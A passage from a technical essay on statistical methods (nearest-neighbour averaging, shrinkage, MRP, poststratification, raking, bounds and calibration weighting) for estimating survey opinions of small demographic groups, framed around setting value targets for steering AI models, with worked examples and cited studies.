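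The estimate of t can also go wrong. When the observed cell averages lie close to the predictions, the usual formula can give w a negative value, which would move the estimate away from the cell's own data. Analysts then set w to zero, so every cell's estimate equals its prediction. According to Datta and Ghosh, this problem becomes rare as the number of cells increases. *Rejoinder* (2011) recounts that specialists still worried about estimates being pulled too far towards the predictions, so the statisticians Lahiri and Pramanik and their co-authors developed procedures to reduce this.

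### Why close matches disappear as traits multiply

Adding traits should help a regression by reducing t, if the survey is large enough to estimate their effects. For neighbours, more traits can make the matches worse. The table shows how many traits would typically differ between a respondent and the target in a hypothetical survey of 1,200 people, where each trait is equally likely to be yes or no and is unrelated to the others.

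| Traits compared | Closest respondent | 100th closest | Randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

About 75 people match the target exactly on four traits, but probably nobody matches on all 20. With 20 traits, the 100th closest respondent differs from the target on seven, compared with ten for a randomly chosen respondent. An estimate from the nearest 100 would then be close to one from the whole sample, so it would be about as biased as the national average.

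Computer scientists call this distance concentration, which Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) define as the tendency of all distances in data with many dimensions to become almost equal. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that under broad conditions the ratio of the farthest point's distance to the nearest point's distance approaches 1 as dimensions increase. They saw the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions in some data. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the difference between the two distances still grows, but more slowly than the distances themselves. Likewise, in the imaginary survey, the average number of mismatches rises in proportion to the number of traits, but the spread around it rises only with the square root of that number.

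Real demographic traits cause less trouble because they are correlated. A person who is 80 is probably retired and may well be widowed, so employment and marital status add little distance of their own. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) shows that the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate depends on how many directions the data vary in near the target, not on the number of columns in the file. Twenty demographic questions might behave like six or seven. Irrelevant traits are still a problem. A regression can give a coefficient near zero to a trait that has no bearing on trust, but an unweighted distance counts a mismatch on it as heavily as a mismatch on age.

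### What pooling does to unusual groups

Partial pooling lowers the average error by making cells look closer to their predictions than they are. Suppose the model predicts 60 per cent for a cell of four respondents whose true share is 75 per cent. With w at about 0.10, the pooled estimate averages 61.4 per cent over repeated surveys, so pooling removes more than nine-tenths of the 15-point difference. With 100 respondents, the estimate would average 71 per cent.

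Across cells in the worked example, true values typically lie 8 points from the regression's predictions. Direct estimates lie 26 points away, because sampling noise exaggerates the differences threefold. Pooled estimates lie only 2.5 points away. A developer who steered a model towards pooled targets for many small groups would therefore understate the differences between those groups that the regression doesn't predict from their traits.

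The classic result on this trade-off comes from the statistician Charles Stein, who worked on it from 1955 and later gave it a practical form with Willard James. It applies to estimating three or more averages, each from its own sample, when the sampling errors are normally distributed with equal variance. The James–Stein estimator moves the sample averages part of the way towards a common point. Its expected total squared error is lower than that of the unadjusted sample averages whatever the true averages are, so it requires no assumption about how the true values are distributed.

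Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, demonstrate it with ten New York hospitals, scored on the results of their heart bypass operations in 1992. Each score has a sampling variance of 1 and the state average is close to 0. The share by which to shrink the scores is

B = (number of hospitals − 2) / (sum of squared scores) = 8 / 11.62 = 0.688.

The data determine how much the scores shrink, since more widely scattered scores would give a larger sum and less shrinkage. B estimates the same quantity as 1 − w. Each hospital's score shrinks to 31 per cent of its original value, so the best falls from 2.05 to 0.64 and the worst rises from −2.15 to −0.67. The estimated total squared error drops from 10 to 4.5.

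The improvement applies only to the total error. Morris and Lysy explain that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error for every hospital, because no estimator of a single average beats the sample average in all circumstances. Some hospitals may get worse estimates, but the gains for the others outweigh the losses.

Pooling can reduce the total error across cells while increasing the error in one of them. In a set of 14 cells, the model predicts 60 per cent for each and is exactly right about 13, but the true share in the last is 90 per cent. The typical gap across the 14 is again 8 points, so with four respondents per cell w is about 0.10. Summed over all the cells, the squared error falls from 0.80 with direct estimates to 0.08 with pooling. The pooled estimate for the unusual cell averages 63 per cent. Pooling more than triples that cell's squared error, from 0.0225 to 0.074, and raises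 its typical error from 15 points to 27. With these numbers, the direct estimate is better once a cell's true share exceeds about 81 per cent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the targets are for. Someone who needs targets for all 14 groups and cares equally about each should pool. But accuracy in the other 13 groups doesn't help someone who wants to steer a model towards the values of one small religious community and has reason to think it unusual. Morris and Lysy raise the related objection that the James–Stein guarantee is based on errors mattering equally in every group, and can fail if some errors matter much more than others.

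Survey cells also violate the condition of equal sampling errors, because they differ in size. According to Morris and Lysy, a guarantee that holds for every possible set of true values would then require small, noisy cells to shrink less than large ones, when they should shrink more. To shrink small cells more, the Fay–Herriot model and MRP give up this guarantee and instead assume that the gaps between the true and predicted values come from one common distribution. A group violates that assumption if it differs from its prediction for reasons unique to it.

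Stated ranges have the same problem. In the 14-cell case, a 95 per cent range is the pooled estimate plus or minus about 15 points. It contains the true value for the 13 ordinary cells practically every time. For the unusual cell, it runs from about 48 to 78 per cent and practically never reaches the true value of 90. Overall coverage is 13 out of 14, or 93 per cent, which is close to the nominal 95 per cent even though the range is useless for the unusual cell.

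### Two ways of weighting other people's answers

Neighbour averages and regression predictions are both weighted combinations of the answers people gave. A neighbour average gives each of k people a weight of 1/k and everyone else zero. A regression prediction gives nearly everyone some weight, which can be negative.

Suppose that a survey reached no older women, and that the share answering "careful" is 50 per cent among younger men, 55 among younger women and 65 among older men. Averaging the two nearest groups, younger women and older men, gives an estimate of 60 per cent for older women. A regression that adds the effects of age and sex gives 55 + 65 − 50 = 70 per cent. The regression is right if age has the same effect on women as on men, in which case the average is 10 points too low. If older women instead match the average of the two nearest groups, the regression is 10 points too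 high. The survey data cannot be used to determine which is true, because they include no older women.

Extrapolating with the regression also increases the variance of the estimate. If the three group averages are equally noisy, adding two and subtracting the third gives six times the variance of averaging two. A multilevel model reduces this variance by pulling the estimated effects of age and sex towards zero, so its estimate would usually fall below 70.

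The methods also differ in how they set the weights. A simple neighbour rule, such as the one in ValuesRAG, sets them by resemblance in the same way for every question. In a multilevel model, the weights depend on each trait's σ, which the model estimates from the answers to the question at hand. Religion can therefore matter a lot for one question and hardly at all for another.

This difference holds for typical versions of the methods, but neighbour methods can also learn from the outcome. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, agree that a poor choice of distance can make prediction impossible, but note that an analyst can learn the distance from data. Random forests and boosting, two of the most successful prediction methods for tables of data, are weighted neighbour methods with a learned distance. Predictive mean matching, which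 picks donors by their predicted answers, does something similar with an ordinary regression.

Chen and Shah also give two reasons to prefer estimating from neighbours. First, the method needs few assumptions about the shape of the relationship, so if people with an unusual combination of traits hold a distinctive opinion, the estimate will reflect it as long as enough similar people answered. Second, the estimates are easy to inspect, because a developer can read the profiles behind a target and notice, for example, that the supposed neighbours of a rural widow all live in cities. A coefficient of 0.3 is much harder to check by eye.

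### Methods in between

The simplest compromise is to keep the pooling formula and change the prediction. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) belongs to a line of work, going back to Fay and Herriot, that shrinks noisy estimates towards any predictor that is informative but biased. The average of a cell's neighbours is one such predictor. In the worked example, the average of 100 neighbours has a mean squared error of 0.0088. Using that in place of t² gives the cell's own four respondents a weight of 0.13 and reduces the typical error from 9.4 points, for the neighbours alone, to 8.8, assuming that the errors of the two averages are unrelated. Any retrieval system that found respondents inside the target cell could use the same adjustment.

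Kernel smoothing replaces the cut-off at k with weights that fall gradually with distance. A Gaussian process builds this idea into a full statistical model. It treats the unknown values of all the cells as correlated, and the correlation between two cells depends on the distance d between their traits:

correlation = exp(−d² / 2ρ²).

The length-scale ρ determines how quickly the correlation between two cells falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ρ and only 0.01 at three times that distance. An analyst can estimate ρ from the answers, and so use the data to help determine how similar people must be before their answers count.

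*Model-based Survey Weighting Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Structured Populations* (Lee, 2026) adds a Gaussian process to a set of effects for broad demographic groups. The estimate for an empty cell is then its group's effect plus an adjustment from similar cells, which shrinks toward zero if none of those cells has respondents. Lee proves that the model reduces to a standard kernel method when the group effects are removed, and to a multilevel regression with linear effects when the correlation takes a simpler form. Smoothing by resemblance and partial pooling are in this sense special cases of one model.

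Lee tested it on an artificial population of 100,000 people, divided into 2,400 cells by city, age, ethnicity, education and marital status. A sample of 2,000 people included members of 657 cells. The table gives typical errors over all the cells, weighted by population and converted from Lee's squared errors.

| Method | Truth follows a logistic formula | Truth varies irregularly between cells |
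|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Gaussian process | 5.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Logistic regression, no pooling | 4.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Logistic regression with pooling priors | 9.2 points | 22.4 points |

Each of the first two methods did best when the truth had the form it assumes, as expected, since Lee generated the irregular truth from a Gaussian process. The size of the loss from choosing the wrong method is more informative. The Gaussian process did less than a point worse when a plain logistic formula was correct, while the plain regression did more than three points worse when that formula was wrong.

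The last row shows that pooling does not always help. The pooled regression did worst in both cases, and when the logistic formula was correct, its error was almost twice that of the unpooled regression. With 2,000 respondents and a correct formula, there was little noise for the priors to remove, and they apparently pulled real effects towards zero. This result is limited evidence against MRP, because Lee used a single best-fitting set of coefficients, whereas MRP normally averages over many plausible sets. The Gaussian process also had the advantage of using known averages for 240 broader groups, which few surveys of values could provide.

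Lee's version shares a weakness with neighbour rules. It uses a single ρ for all the traits, so the numbers the analyst uses to code education and marital status determine how much each contributes to distance. With a separate ρ for each trait, the model could estimate these contributions from the answers, but there would be more quantities to estimate.

Synthetic area weighting approaches the middle ground from the side of weighting. Kuriwaki and Yamauchi (2021), in *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas*, wanted estimates for American congressional districts from surveys with too few people in each. Their method uses every respondent in the survey to estimate every district. A respondent's weight for a district is the product of three numbers:

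- the respondent's ordinary survey weight, which corrects for who took part
- the share of people with the respondent's age, sex and education who live in the district, according to the census
- a similarity score, which is higher if the respondent's other answers, such as party and interest in the news, are typical of the district's respondents.

The similarity score is the new element. MRP can use a personal trait only if the census or a similar source records how many people in each district have it. The score doesn't need these counts, so it can use any question in the survey.

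The method assumes that two people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to give a given answer wherever they live. Kuriwaki and Yamauchi tested part of this assumption by regressing the answer on the traits plus a marker for the district. A clear effect for the marker would mean that the district's respondents differ from respondents elsewhere with the same traits. In their data, most districts showed no clear effect. The same check would suit nearest-neighbour profiles for any group with enough respondents.

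To test the method against known figures, they estimated 2018 turnout from 8,854 survey respondents in Florida and Texas. The synthetic estimates had a typical error of 8.2 points, modestly smaller than MRP's. The two methods' errors were similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Both overestimated turnout because the survey contained too many voters, a problem that no way of sharing information between districts can fix. MRP's estimates also varied too little between districts, as the theory of shrinkage predicts. However, the MRP model was limited, with sex, age and education as its only personal traits.

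A second application shows that weighting can erase differences, as pooling does. Kuriwaki and Yamauchi estimated support for deporting illegal immigrants in Florida's 27 districts. Using only age, sex and education, they got estimates between 40 and 45 per cent for all but one district, even though some districts are mostly Hispanic, some mostly Black and others mostly white. When they added race, party and Hispanic origin, the estimates spread out in a plausible pattern, although there were no true figures to check them against.

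Synthetic area weighting suits places better than demographic cells because it requires people with the same traits both inside and outside the target group. A cell defined by those traits, such as women over 65, has no matching people outside it. An analyst could use the method to estimate the views of older women in one region from those of older women in other regions. However, estimating the similarity score requires data on the target region's respondents, so the method cannot be used for an empty cell.

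## Theory: from cells to a whole population

Most groups that a developer might steer towards span many cells. "Older rural women" includes women of every education level, religion and region, and these cells may answer quite differently. Poststratification, the second step of MRP, combines the cell estimates into one figure for the group:

estimate = Σ Nⱼ·θⱼ / Σ Nⱼ.

Here θⱼ is the estimate for cell j, and Nⱼ is the number of people in that cell in the real population. Both sums run over the cells in the group.

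Suppose that a survey reached 100 older rural women, and that the better-educated ones were more willing to take part.

| Education | Share of respondents | Share of population | Answer "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Secondary | 40% | 30% | 65% |
| Higher | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The plain average of the respondents is 58 per cent (0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 65 + 0.4 × 40). Weighted by population shares, the average is 71.5 per cent (0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.1 × 40). Changing the weights raises the estimate by 13.5 points, even though the cell estimates stay the same.

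The correction reduces precision somewhat. Each woman with primary education now counts as three respondents (0.6 / 0.2), and each woman with higher education as a quarter of one. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. Here it is 49, so the 100 women give about as much precision as 49 equally weighted ones. If the cell estimates are direct averages, the typical sampling error rises from 4.7 to 5.9 points, which is a small increase compared with the 13.5-point bias the correction removes.

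Gelman, Hill and Vehtari give a real example with three cells in *Regression and Other Stories*. In a CBS News poll of October 2016, 45 per cent of likely voters who chose one of the two main candidates preferred Donald Trump. These respondents were 33 per cent Republican, 40 per cent Democratic and 27 per cent independent, whereas exit polls later put the electorate at 33, 36 and 31 per cent. Trump's share was about 91 per cent among Republicans, 5 per cent among Democrats and 49 per cent among independents, so weighting the three groups to match the exit polls raises his total to 47 per cent.

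With direct averages, the formula fails if any cell is empty. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, replaced those averages with predictions from a multilevel model, which let them use far more cells. They applied the method to American pre-election polls. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, tested it on polls from 1988 and 1992 and found that it outperformed the models political scientists more commonly used. They expected it to be used mainly to estimate opinion on issues in each state, rather than to forecast elections.

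The regression also has to make predictions for cells with no respondents. Si (2020) tested this in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* by drawing samples of 1,000 internet users from an artificial population of 50,000. When MRP used only the cells with respondents, its estimates were biased if the empty cells differed from the rest, and its uncertainty ranges often missed the true values. Predicting for every cell in the population gave some of the best results among the methods tested, especially for subgroups.

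Too much pooling can undo the correction. A model without useful predictors pulls each small cell towards the average of the whole sample, the figure that needs correcting. If each cell's estimate in the education example were halfway between its own average and the sample average of 58, the poststratified result would be about 65 per cent instead of 71.5. Si reran an earlier study in which MRP had done worse than competing methods, and found that the model's predictors were only weakly related to the answers, so it had pulled the cell estimates too far towards the average. Including education as a predictor would avoid most of this problem in the example.

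### One cell or many

If the target is a single cell, such as older rural women with primary education, Nⱼ cancels out, so a perfect census would not improve the estimate. Any advantage MRP has over nearest neighbours must then come from partial pooling.

If the target spans several cells, the weights matter when the respondents' mix of cells differs from the population's and the cells also differ in their answers. Both were true of a survey of 504 people with HIV in New York City, which Pitts and colleagues analysed. People in their twenties made up 17.5 per cent of the sample but 5.8 per cent of the population, while people aged 60 or over made up 10.5 per cent of the sample but 29.7 per cent of the population. Because older people were in worse physical health, adjusting for age and other traits lowered the average physical-health score from 49.7 to about 47.3. The adjustment changed that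 score little within each age group, because age had caused most of the imbalance. But the mental-health score for people over 50 fell considerably after adjustment, so some other trait must also have skewed the sample.

The analyst's choice of variables partly determines whether a group is one cell or many. Women over 65 with primary education form one cell in a table of sex, age and education, but several if the table also records religion. Splitting the cell helps if religion predicts the answer and the mix of religions among respondents differs from the population's.

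Population weights can also be applied to cell estimates that don't come from regression. In *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman allow any cell estimate that is a weighted average of people's answers. An average of the nearest neighbours' answers qualifies, so an analyst can compute one for each cell and then poststratify.

In the education example, the 25 respondents closest to women with primary education would be all 20 women in that cell and five with secondary education. Their average would be 77 per cent instead of 80. For the other two cells, all 25 neighbours would come from inside the cell, so the averages would stay at 65 and 40. Poststratifying the three gives 69.7 per cent, less than two points from the estimate based on direct averages. Searching once for "older rural women" and averaging all 100 matches would give 58. Most of the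 improvement therefore comes from the weights rather than from how the cells are estimated. A test that compares MRP with unweighted neighbours on a broad group can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the estimation method. Sample matching already includes such weights.

### People who answer surveys and people who do not

Poststratification corrects the mix of cells but takes the respondents in each cell as typical of everyone in it. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this assumption "missing at random within cells". When it fails, according to Si, the bias in a cell is

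bias = (1 − r)·(respondents' average − non-respondents' average),

where r is the share of the cell's members who respond.

It could easily fail for the trust question, since people who are wary of strangers have a reason to turn an interviewer away. Take a cell of 1,000 people, of whom 600 would answer "careful" and 400 "trusted". If 10 per cent of the careful and 15 per cent of the trusting take part, the survey gets 60 of each and estimates that 50 per cent are careful, when the true share is 60 per cent. The response rate is 12 per cent, and 61.4 per cent of the non-respondents are careful, so the formula also gives a bias of 0.88 × (50 − 61.4), or −10 points.

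With these response rates in all three education cells, and true shares of 80, 65 and 40 per cent, the survey would give 73, 55 and 31 per cent. The plain average of its respondents would be 49 per cent and the poststratified estimate 63, against a true figure of 71.5. Poststratification removes the error from the education mix but not the error from unequal response rates within each cell. A larger survey would only narrow the range around 63, and data from neighbouring cells would not help either, because they come from the same trusting respondents. Pollsters can check for this kind of error against election results, but there is no official count of trusting people to check against.

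Poststratification can even make an estimate worse. If the same survey had reached too many women with primary education, say 90 per cent of the sample, the plain average would be 70.5 per cent, which is almost right because the two errors nearly cancel. Poststratifying would remove only one of them and move the estimate to 63 per cent. By Si's general condition, poststratification reduces the bias if both errors have the same sign, or if the error from the mix of cells is more than twice the error within them. An analyst can't check this for a value question, but in surveys that reach too many educated people and too many trusting people, the two errors probably have the same sign for trust.

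Finer cells make the assumption more plausible. If regular churchgoers are both more trusting and more likely to respond, dividing each cell by church attendance removes that part of the bias. But Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that finer cells are harder to estimate. Dividing the cells this way also requires population figures on church attendance.

### Filling gaps in the population frame

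The population frame must give the number of people in every combination of traits, but a table with those counts often does not exist. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, explains that privacy rules usually limit census tables for small areas to a few variables at a time. Researchers who studied support for same-sex marriage in American state senate districts had to leave out age, because the census does not cross it with race, gender and education at that level. Censuses also omit some traits entirely. *Introduction to MRP* notes that the American census does not record religion or party, and the French census does not record ethnicity. For many value questions, religion and ideology are probably better predictors than age or sex.

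The simplest response is to drop the missing trait, which loses whatever it would have explained. The alternative is to build a synthetic frame from partial information. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group have only primary education and 70 per cent are religious, but that no source says how many are both. A regression has produced these estimates of the share answering "careful":

| | Religious | Not religious |
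|---|---|---|
| Primary education | 85% | 70% |
| More education | 60% | 55% |

One remedy is to assume that the traits are independent. Then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the group are religious with primary education, and the group estimate is 71.7 per cent. *Extending the Use and Prediction Precision of Subnational Public Opinion Estimation* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2017) introduced synthetic frames to MRP so that researchers could use it in countries without detailed census data, and assuming independence is the simplest version of the method. The assumption is usually false, but this does not change the group estimate if the effects of the traits add up, meaning that being religious raises the share by the same number of points at both education levels. In the table, being religious adds 15 points among women with primary education and 5 among the others, so the estimate depends on how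 much the traits overlap.

Raking uses the relationship between education and religion found in a survey instead of assuming that the two are independent. Suppose 30 per cent of respondents are religious with primary education, 10 per cent have primary education and no religion, 20 per cent are religious with more education, and 40 per cent have more education and no religion. The analyst multiplies the two primary-education cells by 1.5 and the other two by two-thirds, so that primary education matches the population's 60 per cent. The religious share is now 58 per cent, so the analyst rescales the religious and non-religious cells to bring it to the population's 70. That pushes primary education up to 65 per cent, so the analyst adjusts education again. After several rounds both totals match, with 51 per cent of the group in the religious, primary-education cell, and the estimate is 72.6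 per cent. Leemann and Wasserfallen's adjusted version stops after one round, so its totals can be wrong. Marbach prefers raking for this reason.

Raking keeps the survey's association between education and religion and assumes that it holds in the population. Because local samples are small, analysts usually take this association from a national survey and apply it to every region. Pitts and colleagues warn that treating the resulting counts as exact makes the stated ranges too narrow. They instead model the number of respondents in each cell, draw 1,000 plausible sets of counts, rake each set and carry the variation through to the final estimate. They tested this in simulations with up to 256 cells and samples of about 800. Estimates from the marginal totals alone were nearly as accurate as those from the full population table, and allowing for uncertain counts improved the coverage for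 one of two outcomes.

Imputation is used when a trait's population totals are unknown. The analyst uses a survey to estimate how the missing trait varies with traits in the census, then splits each census cell accordingly. *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification* (Li and Si, 2022) tested three ways of doing this on an artificial population of 10,000 people, with one yes-or-no trait missing from the population cell counts. For groups defined partly by that trait, ordinary MRP had a bias of at least 3.3 points, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in at most 0.5 per cent of samples. With imputation, the bias was at most 1.1 points and the intervals contained the true value in at least 87 per cent of samples. For groups defined only by the known traits, imputation did not improve on ordinary MRP.

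A developer who wants a target for religious older women should therefore impute religion if the census lacks it. For older women in general, doing so may make little difference. Li and Si found the same pattern in a survey of New Yorkers. Adding visits to food agencies, such as food pantries, hardly changed the estimates of food insecurity by income. But among people with incomes below $35,000, the estimates were about 25 per cent for visitors and about 11 per cent for non-visitors. The method requires the missing trait to have the same relationship to the known traits in the sample as in the population. If religious people respond more readily than others of the same age and education, the imputed frame will contain too many religious people.

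A second, random sample that records all the traits can supply the cell sizes directly. In Si's simulations, a reference sample of 1,000 people corrected the selection bias, but the estimates varied a lot and had wide ranges. Even so, researchers regularly use synthetic frames. Lipps and Schraff got their best predictions of opinion in European regions by combining a synthetic frame with regression trees. *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion* (Morris, 2026) describes a system that uses one to estimate opinion in every American state and congressional district.

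### Bounds instead of a synthetic frame

Marbach proposes to report every estimate consistent with the published tables, rather than choose one synthetic frame. In the education and religion example, 60 per cent of the group have primary education and 70 per cent are religious. These shares add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of the group must be both. At most 60 per cent can be both, because only 60 per cent have primary education. Putting these two extremes into the poststratification formula gives estimates of 70.5 and 73.5 per cent. The estimates from independence (71.7) and raking (72.6) fall inside this interval, as must the estimate from any other frame that matches the two totals.

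With more traits, the calculation requires a computer. Let π_c be the unknown population share of cell c and y_c the model's estimate for it. The bounds are the solutions to two linear programs:

lower bound = the minimum of Σ π_c·y_c

upper bound = the maximum of Σ π_c·y_c.

In both programs, the shares can take any non-negative values that sum to 1 and add up to the totals in every published table. A table of age by sex, for instance, fixes the combined share of the cells that contain women over 65. The bounds are "sharp", meaning that permissible frames can produce every value between them and no value outside. Adding other facts, such as which cells must be empty, can only narrow the interval. To include sampling error, Marbach solves both programs for each of 1,000 draws from the fitted regression.

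Marbach tested the method on four Swiss referendums that Leemann and Wasserfallen had studied, on naturalisation, government communication during campaigns, value-added tax and a ban on new minarets. The census provided the joint distribution of age, sex and education in each of the 26 cantons, and federal election results provided each party's share. The bounds were 1.6 points wide on average. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate values within the bounds had a lower mean squared error than MRP using the census table alone. Adding party shares thus improved the estimates, even without data on how party support varied by age, sex and education.

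Much of this precision came from the regression, which assumed that party had the same effect (on the log-odds scale) for all ages, sexes and education levels. When Marbach let the effect vary, the average width of the bounds rose to 4.6 points. Narrow bounds are therefore reassuring only if the model includes the interactions that matter. The bounds also depend on the party totals being exact, and they don't account for differences between respondents and non-respondents within a cell.

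Adding a trait does not always improve the estimates. For same-sex marriage in 174 American state senate districts, the possible mean squared errors with age added ranged from 0.011 to 0.016, compared with 0.013 for MRP without age. Age predicts these attitudes less well than party predicted the Swiss votes. Leemann and Wasserfallen had reported a clear improvement from adding age, with an error of 0.008, but Marbach traced it to a mistake in the original code that gave each age group the effect of the next-younger one. Correcting the mistake eliminated the improvement.

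A developer setting a value target could use the width of the bounds to decide whether a better frame is worth the effort. If the target for a group lies between 70.5 and 73.5 per cent however religion and education overlap, sampling error will usually matter more than the overlap. There is no particular reason to think the midpoint is right, so a developer who needs one number still has to choose a frame.

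### Weighting first

All these versions of MRP start with a model of the answers. Multilevel calibration weighting and Kuriwaki and Yamauchi's synthetic area weighting start with the sample instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed multilevel calibration weighting because the two standard forms of weighting each have a serious weakness. Raking matches the total for each trait but ignores combinations, such as white voters without a degree in the Midwest, while full poststratification matches every combination but needs at least one respondent in each.

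Their method matches the single-trait totals exactly and the combinations as closely as it reasonably can. It chooses non-negative weights that minimise

Σ (1/λₖ)·(mismatch in k-way combinations)² + (spread of the weights),

where the sum runs over combinations of two or more traits. A small λ forces a closer match, which reduces bias but produces some very large weights and so increases variance. With a very large λ, the method becomes raking. As λ falls towards zero, it approaches full poststratification, provided no cell is empty.

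Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a Pew poll of 2,062 people from October 2016, using a post-election survey of 44,909 as the population. Eight traits made 12,347 cells, and less than a quarter of the population fell in cells with any respondents. They set λ to achieve 95 per cent of the possible improvement in matching combinations, which reduced the effective sample size to 1,099, compared with 1,431 for raking. When they reweighted the national poll to resemble each state in turn, matching combinations gave more accurate estimates of the Republican vote than raking alone.

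A regression can then correct some of the error left after weighting. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this combination double regression with poststratification. Each cell's contribution to the bias is the mismatch in its size multiplied by the model's error for that cell. If the weights make a cell five percentage points too large and the model's estimate for it is off by ten points, the overall estimate moves by only half a point. A moderately good model and moderately good weights can therefore give a more accurate result together than either would alone.

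For value targets, the main advantage of weighting first is that one set of weights works for the hundreds of questions in a values survey, whereas MRP needs a regression for each. Weighting also keeps each person's answers together, as nearest-neighbour profiles do, and represents the population's mix of cells more accurately. But weights can only change how much each respondent counts. If the target is a single empty cell, there is nobody in it to weight, so the estimate must come from a regression or from neighbours.

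## Experiments that hide part of a large survey

Measuring an estimate's error requires the true figure, which nobody knows for a small group. In a survey of 30,000 people, though, even a fairly small group may have a few hundred members, and their average answer can stand in for the truth. The experimenter draws a small sample of, say, 1,500 people, hides everyone else's answers, estimates each group's average and compares it with the full-survey average. Repeating the draw hundreds of times shows each method's typical error and how often its intervals contain the full-survey average.

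The small sample comes from the large survey, so the two share any bias. If wary people had turned interviewers away, as in the earlier example, a method that reproduced the survey's wrong figure would appear perfectly accurate. A random draw also has roughly the same mix of people as the full survey, which leaves poststratification little to correct. The experiments therefore mainly test how well a method works with few respondents.

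### American states and districts

Most of these experiments estimate opinion in places rather than demographic groups. A state spans many cells, so estimating its opinion uses both steps of MRP. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, political scientists at Columbia University, tested the method in 2009 on same-sex marriage and presidential voting. According to Buttice and Highton's *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (2013), direct estimates became much worse as the sample shrank but MRP estimates hardly did, and Lax and Phillips concluded that about 1,400 respondents could give respectable state estimates.

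In their manual *Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R*, Kastellec, Lax and Phillips (2019) work through an example with 6,341 respondents from five polls about same-sex marriage. Their model has 4,896 cells, and the polls reached nobody in Alaska or Hawaii. The model still produces estimates for those two states from their demographic make-up, region, share of evangelical Protestants and Mormons, and 2004 presidential vote. After accounting for these factors, the model's typical remaining difference between states is 0.04 on the log-odds scale, or at most one percentage point.

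Electoral districts are a harder case because there are more of them. Warshaw and Rodden (2010), in *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?*, merged three American surveys into one with more than 100,000 respondents. They set aside about three-quarters of the answers to serve as the truth, drew samples of up to 30,000 from the rest, and repeated this 500 times. The table shows the results for a question about a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage.

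| | Congressional districts | State senate districts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of districts | 436 | 1,942 |
| Smallest sample | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Correlation of MRP with the truth, any sample size | 0.75 or more | 0.65 or more |
| MRP closer than the direct estimate, smallest sample | 81% of comparisons | 80% |
| MRP closer than the direct estimate, sample of 30,000 | 57% of comparisons | 66% |

With a sample of 2,500, an average of fewer than six people per congressional district, MRP had a smaller average error than direct estimates had with 30,000. MRP roughly halved the error in districts with fewer than ten respondents. In districts with more than 120, the two methods did about equally well, as the pooling formula predicts. Warshaw and Rodden repeated the test on five other issues, including abortion and the minimum wage. Averaged over all districts, MRP had the lower error in every draw,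 for every issue and sample size.

### Which part of MRP does the work

Warshaw and Rodden compared simpler versions of their MRP model on samples of 5,000 to show how much each kind of information contributes. Pooling the districts towards the national average, with no other information, gave modest and inconsistent gains. Adding characteristics of each district and state, such as average income and the share of evangelicals, improved the estimates substantially on all six issues. Adding the respondents' own sex, race and education, and then poststratifying, usually brought only a modest further improvement.

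Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2016), in *Comparing Strategies for Estimating Constituency Opinion from National Survey Samples*, tested these ingredients separately for 632 British constituencies. They used more than 90 monthly surveys in which 57,440 people had said whether they disapproved of British membership of the European Union. They made estimates from samples of 2,000 (about three people per constituency), 4,000 and 10,000, and treated the remaining respondents' answers as the truth.

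| Information added | Rise in correlation | Fall in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency characteristics, added to pooling alone | more than 0.3 | more than 1 point |
| Constituency characteristics, added to fuller models | at least 0.1 | at least 0.3 points |
| Individual traits and poststratification | more than 0.05 on average | at least 0.15 points |
| Bordering constituencies, without constituency characteristics | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.65 points |
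| Bordering constituencies, with constituency characteristics | less than 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.2 points |

The constituency characteristics included population density, earnings, religion and party vote shares. Pooling towards the national average, the starting point for the first row, reduced the average error somewhat compared with direct estimates. It barely improved the correlation, because it moves every constituency towards the same figure.

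The last two rows concern a geographical version of the nearest-neighbour idea, which pulls each constituency's estimate towards the average of those that border it. This helped a lot when the model had no other information about the constituencies, but hardly at all once it included their characteristics, because closeness on the map was mostly a proxy for traits that the regression could use directly.

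Individual traits contribute little to constituency estimates, but they probably matter more in estimates for demographic groups. As Hanretty and colleagues explain, an individual trait improves constituency estimates only if it predicts the answer and is more common in some constituencies than in others. Sex fails the second condition because every constituency is about half female. But sex and age do distinguish a group such as older rural women from other groups. A predictor measured for the target itself, such as the cell's answers in an earlier survey, is valuable in both cases.

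Poststratification also has more error to correct when the sample is skewed. Hanretty and colleagues ran a second test against the 2010 general election, using a survey with too few Labour voters and too many Liberal Democrats. Adding individual traits and poststratification to models that already had other information cut the average error by up to 18 per cent. But it increased the error in most comparisons for the Conservatives, whose national support the raw sample had measured well.

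### Eighty-nine questions and a noisy yardstick

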